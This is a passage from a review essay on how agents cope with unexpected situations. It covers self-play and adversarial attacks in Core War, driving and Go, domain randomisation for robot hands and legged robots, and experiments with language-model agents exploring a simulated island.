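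It's unclear whether it would do so before the shops made the change. The language model draws on what people have written, and it can produce only a small part of what the code could express. Still, a model trained on descriptions of millions of situations may include many that a robotics engineer would leave out. *OMNI-EPIC* mainly shows that the system can invent varied tasks that agents can learn. It doesn't compare its agents with others after an undisclosed change, so it is stronger evidence that the list can be widened than that the agents become more robust.

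Parker-Holder proposes training agents inside learned world models, which do not need a hand-written simulator. Genie 3, a video model Google DeepMind announced in August 2025, turns a written description into a scene an agent can move around in for a few minutes. The company reports in *SIMA 2* (2025) that its SIMA 2 agent, which combines the Gemini language model with training in video games, could find its way and follow instructions in Genie 3 worlds it had never seen. The agent could also improve by practising there, with Gemini setting the tasks and judging the results.

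Such worlds contain details that nobody chose to vary, which loosens the bound further. But a learned world may be wrong about unfamiliar situations, as Keller and colleagues suspected of their models in Craftax. For example, a video model might show a robot crossing a flooded street safely because its training data included few videos of robots sinking. SIMA 2's performance in these worlds also reflects what Gemini had already learned, so it doesn't show that the generated worlds made the agent more robust.

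## Opponents as a source of surprise

An environment generator builds only what its designer or its language model can describe. An opponent that is also learning is not limited in this way, because it keeps whatever works against the agent, including tactics nobody thought of. Suppose a rival company's robots start racing ours to the lifts. If our robot learns to take the stairs, the rivals may learn to block them, even if no engineer at either company anticipated this.

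The simplest way to get this effect is self-play, in which an agent trains against copies or earlier versions of itself. *TerraZero* (2026), a paper on simulated driving, calls this an automatic curriculum because the opponents improve whenever the agent does. Supporters also make the stronger claim that an agent trained this way will be competitive against opponents it has never met.

### Going round in circles

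An agent can learn to beat its latest opponent without getting better overall. Suppose a program for rock, paper, scissors begins by always playing rock. Its successor trains against it and learns to always play paper, the next version learns scissors, and the one after that learns rock. Each version wins every game against its predecessor, but the fourth is identical to the first.

Now suppose each new version trains against all the earlier ones. The second version still plays paper. The third faces one rock and one paper, and it also plays paper, which wins one game and draws the other, while scissors would win one and lose one. If two moves are equally good and the new version picks the one that beats the current move, the pool holds between nine and eleven versions of each kind after 30 rounds. A player who picks a version at random from this pool plays each move about a third of the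 time, which is the game's Nash equilibrium, a strategy no opponent can beat on average. The newest version is still easy to beat on its own, so the protection comes from the pool as a whole.

### Programs that fight over memory

*Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2026) tested a growing series of opponents in Core War, a 1984 programming game. Short programs called warriors share the memory of a simulated computer, and the goal is to make the other programs crash. One warrior might scatter fatal instructions through memory, while another copies itself faster than its opponents can destroy the copies.

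The researchers first evolved a separate challenger against each of 294 human-written warriors, rather than against a growing series of opponents. A language model wrote and altered the candidates. MAP-Elites grouped them by how many processes they started and how much memory they used, and kept the best in each group. As a group, the challengers could beat or draw with 96.3 percent of the human-written warriors. A single challenger could beat or draw with only 27.9 percent on average, because it had mostly learned to beat one opponent.

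In the main experiment, the researchers evolved each new warrior to defeat its predecessors, and repeated this from 96 starting points. Later warriors beat or drew with a growing share of 317 human-written warriors that they hadn't faced in training. One of the best beat 80 percent, drew with another 4 percent and lost to the rest. The language model's prior knowledge of the game can't explain much of this, because the programs it wrote on its first attempt beat only 1.7 percent of the human-written warriors on average.

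This is good evidence for the claim about unfamiliar opponents, and it supports the rock, paper, scissors example. Warriors that evolved against up to ten previous champions formed 77 percent fewer three-way cycles than warriors that evolved against only the latest champion. But both groups improved against human-written warriors, so even evolving against one opponent at a time helps if that opponent keeps changing.

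Later warriors also came from more rounds of search, because each round started from the earlier champions. Researchers could test whether the rivals have to keep changing by evolving a warrior for just as long against a fixed but varied group.

Diversity helped the search find strong warriors. When Kumar and colleagues replaced the MAP-Elites grid with a single cell, the search produced weaker ones, especially in later rounds. But competition pushed the winners from separate runs toward one general-purpose style of behavior, even though their code stayed different.

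### Driving among copies

*Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) describes the largest test of self-play outside games. In its simulator, Gigaflow, one neural network controls up to 150 road users in each town. The agents earn rewards for reaching their destinations and lose points for collisions, running red lights and harsh braking. The weights on these rewards and penalties vary at random between agents, so some drive cautiously, some run red lights and a few drive against the traffic. Each agent has access only to its own weights, so it has to cope with drivers it can't predict.

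A full training run covered 1.6 billion kilometres in under ten days on one machine with eight graphics processors. The policy was trained without human driving data, yet it beat the best specialised systems on three outside benchmarks. On nuPlan, it had 15 collisions in 1,118 scenarios, and the researchers attributed all 15 to faulty starting positions, sensor noise or other road users. On Waymax, it had 187 collisions in 44,097 scenarios, and they judged that the policy could have avoided five of them. The researchers were assessing their own system, but the collision totals are low even without their assessments.

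The policy also handled situations that nobody had scripted. In one test, it changed its route because of an obstruction 156 metres ahead. In another, road closures forced three streams of traffic to merge without lights, and every car got through. Many such skills appeared only after 90 million kilometres or more.

The trained policy's safety record in Gigaflow is weaker evidence than its benchmark results, because every other driver in that simulation was a copy of the same policy. The researchers had also reduced the random noise and set all the drivers to put safety first. Under these conditions, the policy drove for an average of 17.5 years, or more than 3 million kilometres, between incidents. American drivers have about one police-reported crash per 829,000 kilometres. The benchmark traffic was unfamiliar to the policy but still fairly predictable, since the cars in nuPlan and Waymax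 followed versions of the Intelligent Driver Model, a formula that sets a car's speed by the gap to the vehicle ahead.

Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Self-Play and Scale*, trained drivers by self-play without random driving styles. These drivers caused almost no collisions among copies of themselves, but at least ten times as many among cars that followed the formula. The collision rate among formula-driven cars didn't steadily improve over 100 billion steps of training. On 1,000 difficult scenarios, the drivers' average score was 59 out of 100 among copies, 45 among formula-driven cars, and 37 among recorded traffic that couldn't react to them.

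Distelzweig and colleagues conclude that the drivers overfitted to their training opponents. The collisions are stronger evidence for this than the scores, because the score of a rule-based planner that had never trained against anyone also dropped, from 29 to 24 and 21. The self-play traffic was therefore probably easier for any agent to drive in.

Distelzweig and colleagues credit Gigaflow's random driving styles with narrowing the gap. That is plausible, but Gigaflow also trained for about ten times as many steps. A direct test would train the same network with and without the random styles for the same number of steps, then test both versions among drivers they had not trained with.

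Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, used a similar method on the map of a real city and got varied driving styles, but their policies performed worse than Gigaflow on two of its benchmarks. Some policies had learned to exploit the reward at traffic lights, and nothing in the reward encouraged them to halt at stop signs. More varied opponents wouldn't supply that missing incentive. Gigaflow's variety is also limited. Its cars, cyclists and pedestrians all move by the same equations and choose destinations in the same way, as *SHRED* (2026) points out. *SHRED* instead gives each type its own equations and its own way of choosing destinations.

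Driving poses a further problem because it is partly cooperative. *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (2025) notes that most of self-play's successes have been in variants of zero-sum games, where one side's gain is the other's loss. Drivers who meet at a narrow bridge, however, both gain from agreeing on who goes first. Copies of one policy can settle on a convention that works perfectly among themselves but causes a crash when one of them meets a person. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026) tries to prevent this by adding a little human driving data to the training.

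### Beating a superhuman Go program by playing badly

Go should suit self-play better because it is zero-sum, its rules never change, and idealised forms of self-play provably converge to an equilibrium that no opponent can exploit. KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, learned by self-play and is far stronger than any human.

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program solely to beat the Go program KataGo. The adversary played against a frozen copy of KataGo and could use KataGo's network to predict its replies. It first won by luring KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. A simple hard-coded rule stopped this completely. The researchers then attacked the patched program and found a deeper weakness.

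The new adversary gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then captures the whole ring. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99 percent for most of the game, and the estimate often doesn't fall until one move before the capture. The adversary was trained with 14 percent of the computing used to train KataGo, and it won more than 97 percent of games against KataGo at a superhuman setting. Even when KataGo examined 10 million positions before each move, which can take over an hour, the adversary won 72 percent of 50 games.

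The adversary beats KataGo but is a poor Go player that loses to amateurs. KataGo beats professionals, who beat amateurs, so wins can run in a circle, as in rock, paper, scissors, even at a superhuman level of play.

People can also copy the adversary's strategy. One of the researchers, a Go expert, studied its games and then won over 90 percent of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot without a computer's help. The researcher even won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start, an advantage that would almost guarantee a human professional a win. *Adversarial policies in Go*, the project's website, describes the strategy as simple enough for an amateur.

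The adversary had access to KataGo's network and searched for its worst case. A determined search will probably find a flaw in any complex system, and most surprises aren't designed to defeat the agent, so the test could be called unfairly harsh. But the flaw isn't limited to KataGo. With no further training, the same adversary also won 6.1 percent of games against Leela Zero and 3.5 percent against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. Those rates are low, but a player that loses to amateurs should never beat a superhuman program.

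The ring positions are also legal in Go, which KataGo had played millions of times. Self-play apparently gave neither side much reason to create them, so the network never learned to judge them. Competition prepares an agent for what its competitors tend to do. If those competitors all learned the same way, training can leave large parts of the game unexplored. The win rate doesn't reflect this weakness because none of the agents reach those positions in training.

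### What the defences achieved

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*. The first was already in use: KataGo's developer had started a small share of its training games from ring positions. For the second, the researchers ran nine rounds in which an attacker and a defender took turns training against each other. For the third, they trained a new Go program with a vision transformer, a different kind of neural network, in case the standard kind caused the weakness. The table gives the attackers' win rates and the number of search steps the defending program used per move.

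| Defence | Original ring attack | Newly trained attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Practice from ring positions (December 2023 version) | Almost never wins | 65% at 4,096 steps; 91% at 512 steps with a different trick |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Wins a few percent at most | 42% at 65,536 steps; 81% at 512 steps |
| Vision transformer | 2.5% at 512 steps | 78% at 65,536 steps |

The defences made attacks harder. *Beyond the Board*, an account by the research group FAR.AI, reports that the attack that won 65 percent of games against the December 2023 version won 27 percent when KataGo searched 65,536 steps. The attack that won 81 percent against the nine-round defender won 4 percent when that defender searched 4,096 steps, but this attack had needed less than 5 percent as much computing as the defender. After KataGo's developer added positions from two of the new attacks to its training,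 another ring attack won 56 percent of games against the May 2024 version.

The nine rounds resemble the growing line of rivals in Core War. The final defender beat nearly all the earlier attackers, much as later warriors beat a wide range of unfamiliar opponents. But all nine attackers used some form of ring, so there was little variety among them. The network still had to learn to stop each variation almost from scratch, although a person who knows how to stop one can easily stop the others.

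The two results also measure different kinds of robustness. People didn't write the 317 Core War programs to defeat the evolved warriors, so those tests show how well the warriors handle unfamiliar opponents. The new Go attackers trained specifically to find the defender's weaknesses. An agent can do well against most unfamiliar opponents and still lose to one trained to exploit its weaknesses.

The weakness may well persist. Ke Jie, a leading professional who lost to AlphaGo in 2017, said in a livestream in August that people can now beat the strongest programs by playing chaotic, foolish-looking moves, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (*围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式*, 2026). His remark was not a test of a particular version, but it fits the earlier findings.

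### Choosing opponents and hunting for weaknesses

Researchers can try to add the missing variety deliberately. Samvelyan's Maestro does this by keeping a population of earlier opponents and, for each one, a separate store of levels where the agent has high regret. It then trains the agent on the most useful pairs of opponent and level.

Choosing the opponent and the environment separately can miss the most useful pairing. Suppose that in a game of laser tag, a sprinter produces a regret of 0.5 in both an open arena and a maze, while an ambusher produces 0 in the arena and 0.8 in the maze. A program that chose the opponent first, by average regret, would pick the sprinter and miss the ambusher in the maze, the pairing with the highest regret. Samvelyan tested Maestro's agents on hand-designed laser tag arenas and on Formula One circuits that were not part of their training, and reports that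 the curriculum makes agents more robust and general. But Maestro's opponents still come from the same training process, so they may share its blind spots.

Another method in the thesis, MADRID, looks for those blind spots after training. Samvelyan applied it to TiZero, a leading agent for simulated football. MADRID divides the pitch into 160 cells and, for each cell the ball can start in, uses MAP-Elites to collect the starting positions from which TiZero does worst compared with a reference policy. It found weaknesses across the pitch, including some involving the offside rule. The search can place the ball and players anywhere, so it reaches positions that might never arise in matches between well-trained teams. But a map organised by ball position won't necessarily separate weaknesses that depend on the score or on tired players.

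Explicit diversity among opponents therefore seems to narrow the gap, but nobody has shown that diversity closes it. The strongest positive case, Gigaflow, changed the amount of training as well as the variety. In Go, Tseng and colleagues suggest training against a broader population of strategies, but did not test this. In their nine-round experiment, finding new attacks took 18 times as much computing as training the defender.

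Even a perfect population of opponents would cover only the surprises that an opponent can cause within the rules. A Go player can build a strange ring but can't enlarge the board or change what counts as a capture. Similarly, rival delivery robots can't make the shops switch to a shared locker.

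## Robots and vehicles in the physical world

A robot in the physical world can face surprises that no opponent could create. A delivery robot's battery weakens, its wheels wear smooth and its parcels shift as it turns. Practice on real streets is slow and expensive, so engineers often train robots in simulators, where these changes happen only if somebody programs them.

### What simulators get wrong

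Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, distinguish two gaps. The reality gap is the difference between the simulated world and the real one. The performance gap is the effect of that difference on a particular policy:

G = |J(sim) − J(real)|

where J is the policy's average total reward. If the robot delivers 95 of every 100 parcels in the simulator and 60 on real streets, and each delivery is worth 1, the performance gap is 35. Engineers care more about the performance gap, because a policy can succeed despite an inaccurate simulator as long as its behaviour doesn't depend on the parts that are wrong.

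Contact is one of the hardest things to simulate. Real materials deform under pressure, and a gripped object can stick, slip and stick again, but simulators usually reduce all this to a few contact points and a simple rule for friction. Real motors respond late, and they lose force when battery voltage drops under load. Heat and wear change the machine over time. Training can make these errors worse, because a learning algorithm keeps whatever earns reward in the simulator, including movements that work only because the physics is wrong.

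One remedy for a mismatch between the simulator and the real robot is to measure the robot and correct the simulator. Another is domain randomisation, which varies the simulator's settings during training. If engineers don't know how well the tyres grip wet paving, they can vary the grip from very slippery to very firm, so the robot learns to drive across a range that probably includes the true value. A policy with a memory can do better still, because it can brake once, measure how far the robot slides, and adjust its driving.

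Randomising simulated training images can make a vision system much more accurate on real ones. In *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2019) trained a network on simulated images to estimate a cube's orientation. Randomising the lighting, colours and camera positions reduced its average error on real images from 129 degrees to 8, while its error on simulated images rose from 4 degrees to 7.

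Crossing the reality gap between simulation and the physical world mostly involves known risks, since engineers know that grip will vary even if they don't know by how much. If a robot also copes with conditions that no setting in the simulator represents, that is better evidence that it can handle the unexpected.

### A robot hand with ever wider training

Choosing the ranges by hand takes a lot of trial and error. Akkaya and colleagues at OpenAI automated the choice for a five-fingered robot hand. Their method, automatic domain randomisation, starts with a single simulated world based on measurements of the real hand, then widens the range of each setting as the policy improves.

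Suppose the hand is practising with cubes between 55 and 59 millimetres wide. From time to time the program fixes the width at 59, picks all the other settings at random and records how well the policy does. If the average result over many such attempts is above an upper threshold, the program raises the limit to 60. If it is below a lower threshold, the program reduces the limit to 58. It adjusts the lower limit and the ranges of all the other settings in the same way. By the end of training on the Rubik's cube, the width ranged from 49 to 66 millimetres, the mass from 36 to 158 grams, and gravity from 6 to 14 metres per second squared, although gravity in the laboratory was always about 9.8.

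The researchers measured the overall breadth of training as

H = (1/d) [log(b₁ − a₁) + log(b₂ − a₂) + … + log(b_d − a_d)]

where d is the number of settings and aᵢ and bᵢ are the limits of setting i. Doubling every range adds log 2, or about 0.69.

They first tested the method on a simpler task, turning a block to one requested position after another. A trial ended when the hand dropped the block, ran out of time or reached 50 successes. Each policy had 500 trials in simulation and 10 on the real hand.

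| Training | Breadth H | Mean successes, simulated | Mean successes, real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-set ranges, 14 days | −0.35 at most | 42.5 | 2.7 |
| Automatic, 4 days | −0.14 | 34.4 | 3.2 |
| Automatic, 14 days | 0.13 | 40.5 | 13.3 |
| Automatic, longer and at larger scale | 0.39 | 46.7 | 32.0 |

The two 14-day policies had the same network, learning settings and training time. The automatic ranges were typically at least 1.6 times as wide as the hand-set ones, and the policy trained with them did almost five times as well on the real hand, despite a slightly lower score in simulation. But the hand-set ranges dated from an earlier version of the equipment and hadn't been retuned, so some of the advantage may come from starting with up-to-date measurements.

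The researchers also compared gradually widening ranges with fixed ones. They took the ranges that the automatic method had reached at four points in its training, held each set fixed, and trained new policies on them from scratch. The policy with growing ranges learned much faster than any of the new policies, which took longer to learn when their fixed ranges were wider. This is good evidence that gradual growth makes varied training easier. However, the researchers ran this comparison only in simulation, and the method widens a range when the agent becomes competent, not when it finds something new.

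### Gloves, a blanket and a toy giraffe

The Rubik's cube was a much harder test. Ordinary software worked out the moves, so the policy only had to learn to carry them out with the hand's fingers. To save labour, each trial began with a solved cube that the hand had to scramble, which is as difficult as solving it. The chosen scramble took 43 steps, made up of 26 face turns and 17 flips of the whole cube.

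The best policy completed at least half the Rubik's Cube scramble in six of ten trials and all of it in two, using a cube with built-in sensors that reported the angle of each face. When it had to estimate those angles from camera images, it reached the halfway point in two trials and never finished.

Here the policies trained for two weeks all performed poorly. The one with hand-set ranges averaged 1.8 successful steps, and the one with automatic ranges 3.8. The best policy averaged 26.8, but it had trained for months at a larger scale, with repeated improvements to the simulator and the network. The total experience came to about 13,000 simulated years. The amount and breadth of practice grew together, so we can't say how much each contributed.

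In OpenAI's *Solving Rubik's Cube with a robot hand* (2019), researchers put a rubber glove on the hand, tied fingers together, covered the hand with a blanket, and poked the cube with a pen and a toy giraffe. The hand still managed several turns and flips under all these conditions, but nobody measured how often it succeeded. Although the system had never seen the giraffe in training, as the paper points out, its training had included disturbances generated by random neural networks, so a poke was less unfamiliar than it looks.

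In simulation, the policy took about 5.6 seconds to flip the cube the first time, but eventually needed only 4. Its network's weights were fixed, so the improvement came from its memory. When the researchers disabled a random joint after the tenth flip, failures rose sharply and then became less frequent. The policy never did quite as well as one that had started with the joint already broken, perhaps because its memory still held information about the intact hand.

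The researchers also trained a small network to predict from the policy's memory whether the cube was larger or smaller than average. Its accuracy was no better than chance at the start of a trial but rose above 80 percent within about ten seconds. For the Rubik's cube's mass, accuracy reached only 50 to 60 percent, probably because mass matters less for turning a face. The policy had evidently learned to gather the information it needed, although it was not rewarded for exploring.

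### Mud, snow and rubble

*Learning Quadrupedal Locomotion over Challenging Terrain* (Lee, Hwangbo and colleagues, 2020) describes one of the best cases of a robot succeeding outside its training conditions. The four-legged robot practised in simulation, on terrain without mud, snow or rubble. It had no cameras and relied on sensors in its joints and body.

A program kept a collection of terrain settings, such as step height, and estimated how reliably the current policy could cross each terrain. It favoured terrain that was neither too easy nor too hard. This resembles POET's obstacle courses, but a single policy trained on all the terrain, and the program did not favour terrain for being new.

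The physical robot walked through mud, snow and rubble without further training, and carried a 10-kilogram load that nobody had simulated. These are stronger tests than a new arrangement of steps, because the robot had never practised on soft or loose ground.

The lack of cameras may have helped. A robot that only feels the ground can't tell snow from a step that is lower than expected, or wet leaves from a slippery floor. Much of the ground that looks new to a person may therefore have produced sensor readings like those in training. If so, the robot succeeded because its training covered the forces that soft and loose ground produce, even though it didn't include such ground.

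In simulation, the adaptive curriculum led to better walking than terrain picked uniformly at random, so choosing suitable terrain had some benefit beyond variety. We don't know how the policy trained on random terrain would have done in the mud. A robot walking blind also can't detect a gap until it has put a foot in it. A later controller, also trained only in simulation, added vision. The announcement *Paper published in Science Robotics* reports that a robot using it completed an hour-long mountain hike in Switzerland without a fall, in the time a hiking guide recommends for people.

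### Choosing tasks by learning progress

A newer curriculum for four-legged robots comes closer to curiosity. *Scaling Rough Terrain Locomotion with Automatic Curriculum Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Li and Hutter, 2026) combines five forward speeds, six turning speeds, five types of terrain and four levels of difficulty into 600 tasks. Nobody could order these from easiest to hardest by hand, because it isn't clear, for example, whether walking slowly upstairs is harder than running on rough ground.

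Their program instead measures learning progress, the change in a task's average reward since the last evaluation. It chooses each task with probability proportional to e^(LP/β), where LP is the task's learning progress and β controls how selective the program is. If β is 0.1, a task whose average reward has just risen by 0.2 gets e² (about 7.4) times as much practice as one whose reward hasn't changed. Impossible tasks and tasks the robot has already mastered get little practice because it makes no progress on them.

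After 1,500 rounds of training in simulation, the robot succeeded at 80 percent of the tasks. Most of the alternatives, which included uniform sampling and prioritised level replay, did not reach that level even after 3,000 rounds. All the methods chose from the same tasks, so the benefit came from the choice of tasks, not from a wider range of experience. Prioritised replay did poorly partly because its prediction errors differed little between tasks, much as Rutherford and colleagues had found in simulated navigation.

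The physical robot then reached 2.5 metres per second on stairs, slopes and gravel. Its training transferred impressively well from simulation to the real world, but this was only a weak test of unexpected terrain because the simulator had included stairs, slopes and rough ground. The method also does not prioritise novelty as such, since a task the robot has hardly tried gets extra practice only if its reward is rising.

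Merely making training harder on a fixed schedule can fail. In *High-speed control and navigation for quadrupedal robots on complex and discrete terrain* (2025), a robot learned to run across stepping stones. When the courses got harder in a fixed order, the robot improved until they were moderately hard, but it stopped improving from the fifth stage on because too many courses had become impossible. The researchers used a learned course generator instead.

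### A locked knee

*LocoFormer* (Liu, Pathak and Agarwal, 2025) randomises the robot's body as well as its surroundings. The policy was trained in simulation on a huge range of computer-generated robots with two or four legs, and sometimes wheels. It was given no description of its body and had to infer it from a memory that could span about 18 seconds, including earlier falls. Most walking policies have a memory of less than one second.

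The researchers tested it in simulation on ten commercial and research robots that weren't in the training set. The score is the average progress toward a goal, where 1 means the robot reached it.

| Policy | Average score |
|---|---|
| LocoFormer, at once | 0.96 |
| LocoFormer, after five seconds of practice | 0.98 |
| Same training, different kind of memory network | 0.37 |
| Told the robot's build, but with a short memory | 0.78 |
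| Specialist trained on each robot | 0.99 |

The policy in the third row had the same varied training and still did badly, so variety helps only an agent that can use it.

On physical robots, LocoFormer walked on the other three legs when one knee locked, switched from rolling to walking when another robot's wheels locked, and adapted to stilts. It often adjusts within seconds and without a stored collection of gaits, whereas the damaged six-legged robot needed about eight trials to find a working gait in its repertoire.

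The policy's training did not include locked joints, but it did include large variations in how far joints could move. A locked knee is an extreme case of a joint with a narrow range, so the policy's success seems to come from very broad randomisation and a memory long enough to benefit from it. Liu and colleagues did not reward the policy for seeking novelty.

### Curious robots

Researchers use curiosity rewards to train physical robots, but mostly to solve problems other than handling the unexpected. In *Learning Bipedal Locomotion on Gear-Driven Humanoid Robot Using Foot-Mounted IMUs* (2025), a simulated humanoid learned to shuffle with its feet barely off the ground because lifting them risked a fall, even though it earned a reward for lifting them. Adding a curiosity reward called random network distillation made it try other ways of placing its feet.

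The designers rewarded the robot only for unfamiliar combinations of foot position and ground height, not for anything new it could sense. So they still decided which differences were worth exploring, much as they would in novelty search.

*Think on your feet* (2025) uses a count-based reward to make a simulated humanoid try less familiar joint positions while it learns to change gaits. Its movements scored higher for being humanlike, and the scores varied less. Exploration during training evidently doesn't necessarily make behaviour more varied afterwards, and may simply help the agent find a better solution.

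Some robots also learn from curiosity in the real world. *Image-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsically Motivated Stimuli* (2024) rewards a robot for novelty and surprise in its camera images while it learns to manipulate objects, in simulation and on physical machines. The paper reports that these rewards can help when the task itself seldom provides any. Similarly, URSA built its repertoire through physical practice.

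Aljalbout and colleagues describe a more selective kind of exploration. In one method, a robot learns movements that reveal important physical properties, performs them in the real world, and uses the results to correct its model before planning the task. A delivery robot, for example, might nudge a parcel to find out how heavy it is. Curiosity ought to help most in cases like this, where the robot explores after a change. But the robot investigates only properties that matter to its task, and the engineer has usually decided in advance what those could be.

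These examples support curiosity as a way to learn a task or measure an object, not as preparation for surprises.

### Robots in unfamiliar homes

General-purpose robot models start from a network trained on images and text, then learn to turn a camera view and an instruction into movement. They don't rely on curiosity or increasingly difficult challenges. *π0.5* (2025) describes one of the best known, which learned from several kinds of robot and from web data. The researchers tested it only in places that were not in its training data, including three real homes.

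They also asked how performance in new places depends on how many places the training data covers. This question concerns variety rather than novelty seeking, because the robot did not choose its own experience.

An unfamiliar kitchen still has familiar things in it, such as a sink, drawers and plates. *How VLAs (Really) Work In Open-World Environments* (2026) reports promising results from the model at making beds, cleaning and sorting objects, but calls for more realistic tests that combine long tasks, movement around a building and spatial reasoning. Even those tests would not show what a robot does when someone changes the household's rules.

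### Driving in a new country

In January 2025, Lehman and colleagues gave the example of a driving policy trained in America, and called moving it to Britain unaided "exceedingly ambitious". People regularly make the same move, though they find it uncomfortable.

After the move, cars keep to the other side, roundabouts are common, and signs and road markings differ. These are big changes, but an engineer can list them all before the first car is shipped. A failure would therefore show poor zero-shot generalisation, but wouldn't by itself show that the policy can't handle unknown unknowns. A lorry carrying traffic lights, which a person immediately recognises as cargo, is another of Lehman and colleagues' examples and comes closer to an unknown unknown.

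To test whether varied experience helps a self-driving car in an unfamiliar country, a company could train one policy on 10,000 hours of driving in a single country and another on 1,000 hours in each of ten countries, then test both in an eleventh. If the second did better, the likely reason would be its broader experience, since both had the same amount of data. A third policy could choose roads where its predictions were least accurate, which would also test novelty seeking.

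Developers could also generate events that their cars have never recorded, such as an elephant in the road. Practice with the elephant might teach a car to respond sensibly to any large, slow animal, but only a test with something the developers hadn't generated would show whether it had.

### Wear, breakage and ten trials

Hardware limits how much anyone can learn from these experiments. Akkaya and colleagues ran each policy ten times on the real hand because trials were expensive. If a policy solves a fully scrambled cube in two of ten trials, the 95 percent confidence interval for its true success rate is about 3 to 56 percent. A simulator can repeat a trial 10,000 times from exactly the same starting position, but with a real hand, a person has to pick up the cube whenever the hand drops it.

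The machine also changes between trials. When Akkaya and colleagues reran a policy from their earlier work on the block task, its average fell from 18.8 successes to 4.0. They had changed both the hand and the simulator since the first test, which they presume caused the drop. A small laboratory upgrade can therefore affect performance more than many of the changes researchers introduce on purpose.

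Tendons in the hand wore out and parts broke. The team enlarged a pulley in the wrist, which made that tendon last more than three times as long, and improved the tensioners, which made the finger tendons last five to ten times as long. They also manually limited the force of each motor, keeping it as low as the task allowed. A policy can try a violent twist of the fingers a million times in a simulator without damage, but trying it once on the real hand might break something and stop work for the day.

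Engineers therefore add safeguards, such as virtual walls that a robot may not cross and electronics that cap the current to its motors. Aljalbout and colleagues point out that simulators often leave these out, so the safeguards can make a robot behave in ways that its policy's training did not cover. They are a particular problem for a curious robot because they often block the unfamiliar movements that would earn it the most reward. Without them, however, the robot may break before it can use what it has learned.

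## Language-model agents in changed and unfamiliar worlds

A language-model agent consists of a language model and a program that carries out the commands the model writes and returns the results. It has no moving parts to wear out, so researchers can let it make thousands of mistakes. Most policies that walk, drive or play games start from random weights, but this kind of agent starts with what the model learned from a vast amount of text. The model's weights normally stay fixed during use, so the agent has to keep anything new it learns in its context, which is the text the model can currently read, or in files it can reopen later.

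### Thirty hours on an island

In *Is this machine playing?*, Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026) put 13 copies of a language-model agent called Eko in a simulated world for thirty hours without a task. Eko is the coding assistant Claude Code, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, with a simulated body and two memory files, one for events and one for facts and techniques. Its world is an island with platforms of different heights, a tall pillar called the Spire, twelve cubes, a rock and a ring. Eko reads a list of positions and shapes instead of seeing pictures, and it acts with six commands: move, jump, stop, pick up, place and throw.

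Every hour, the program clears the model's context and resets the island, keeping only the agent's files. If the agent stops, it receives an automatic message to "just continue doing whatever you want to do".

The agents built towers, climbed, bowled with the rock and laid out cubes as constellations. Eight reached the top of the Spire. Almost all discovered that throwing the rock hard produces extra cubes, a feature the designers had hidden for them to find. One agent spent most of its time making pictures on the ground and never got onto a platform.

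A file in the agents' workspace gave them some direction by describing them as naturally curious and easily bored. But five more agents without that file, and with a shorter prompt, took up a similar range of activities. Five agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and five on Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 had the file but did far less. The tendency to explore seems to depend more on the model than on being told to be curious.

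Cloos and colleagues then gave the 13 experienced agents four goals, with an hour for each, and compared them with 13 agents that had the same model and instructions but empty memory files.

| Goal | After 30 hours on the island | No experience |
|---|---|---|
| Build as many five-cube towers as possible | 8 of 13 built more than two; the best built 16 | 2 of 13 built more than two; the best built 6 |
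| Put objects on top of the Spire | 10.3 on average | 3.5 on average |
| Throw a cube onto the Spire without climbing a platform | 3 of 13 failed | More than half failed |
| Build the tallest single column | Similar scores, but two agents managed only 4 cubes | Similar scores, and every agent beat 4 cubes |

The weights were identical, so the benefit had to come from the notes. To check this, the researchers deleted specific knowledge from three agents' files and ran each edited agent five times on every goal. When one agent lost its notes on making cubes with the rock, its tower count fell from six to two, and its scores on the other three goals stayed the same. One would expect a drop to two, because the island starts with enough cubes for only two towers.

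### A rule the designers did not know about

About half of the agents learned that a cube goes much higher if they throw it while jumping. One of them measured the effect. A gentle throw straight up from the ground peaked at 8.8 units, and the same throw during a jump peaked at 25.6, well above the 20-unit Spire. The agent reasoned that the cube picked up the speed of the agent's body, so a throw on the way down should peak lower than one from the ground. When it tried this, the cube reached only 8.1.

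The designers did not know their island allowed this. They had used Codex, another coding assistant, to write the island's code, and Codex had added the rule without being asked. When the researchers deleted all mention of the technique from one agent's files, the agent took 19 minutes to land a cube on the Spire, up from 60 seconds.

Unusually, the experimenters had not planned the surprise. But the rule was an opportunity rather than a danger, since an agent that overlooked it lost nothing until someone set a goal that required it. The result is good evidence that free exploration can uncover useful facts no one planned to teach, which is a different ability from coping when something goes wrong.

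### Notes that were wrong

Some notes harmed the agents' performance. The agent that never climbed had recorded as a "verified" fact that jumping barely lifts the body, and had added advice not to waste time climbing. It followed that advice for the rest of its thirty hours and again in the tests. Another agent had noted that placing cubes is an unreliable way to stack them and that throwing works better. When the researchers deleted this claim, the agent built significantly taller columns.

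A mistaken note of this kind is hard to correct because it discourages the attempt that would disprove it. But the agents could sometimes catch their own errors. One recorded 50 cycles of juggling two cubes, then noticed that all 50 had taken 2.4 seconds, although a single throw takes about 2.6 seconds to go up and come down. It worked out that its program had been catching the cubes just after releasing them, cancelled the record and tried again under stricter rules. The juggling result itself contained evidence of the error, whereas an agent that has stopped jumping gets no such evidence.

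### What the island can't settle

The experienced agents had new goals but already knew the island. Their notes included exact coordinates and a ten-step route up the Spire. Similarly, a delivery robot that has spent a month driving around a town will do well on its first day of work there. If the researchers had moved the Spire or stopped the rock from producing cubes, those notes might have hindered the agents, as the false notes did.

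No group spent thirty hours on directed practice, either. Agents assigned exercises in stacking, climbing and throwing for that time might have learned as much, or more. Because the knowledge is in text files, it would also be easy to separate the effect of exploring from the effect of having the findings, by giving one agent's notes to a new agent and testing both on a changed island.

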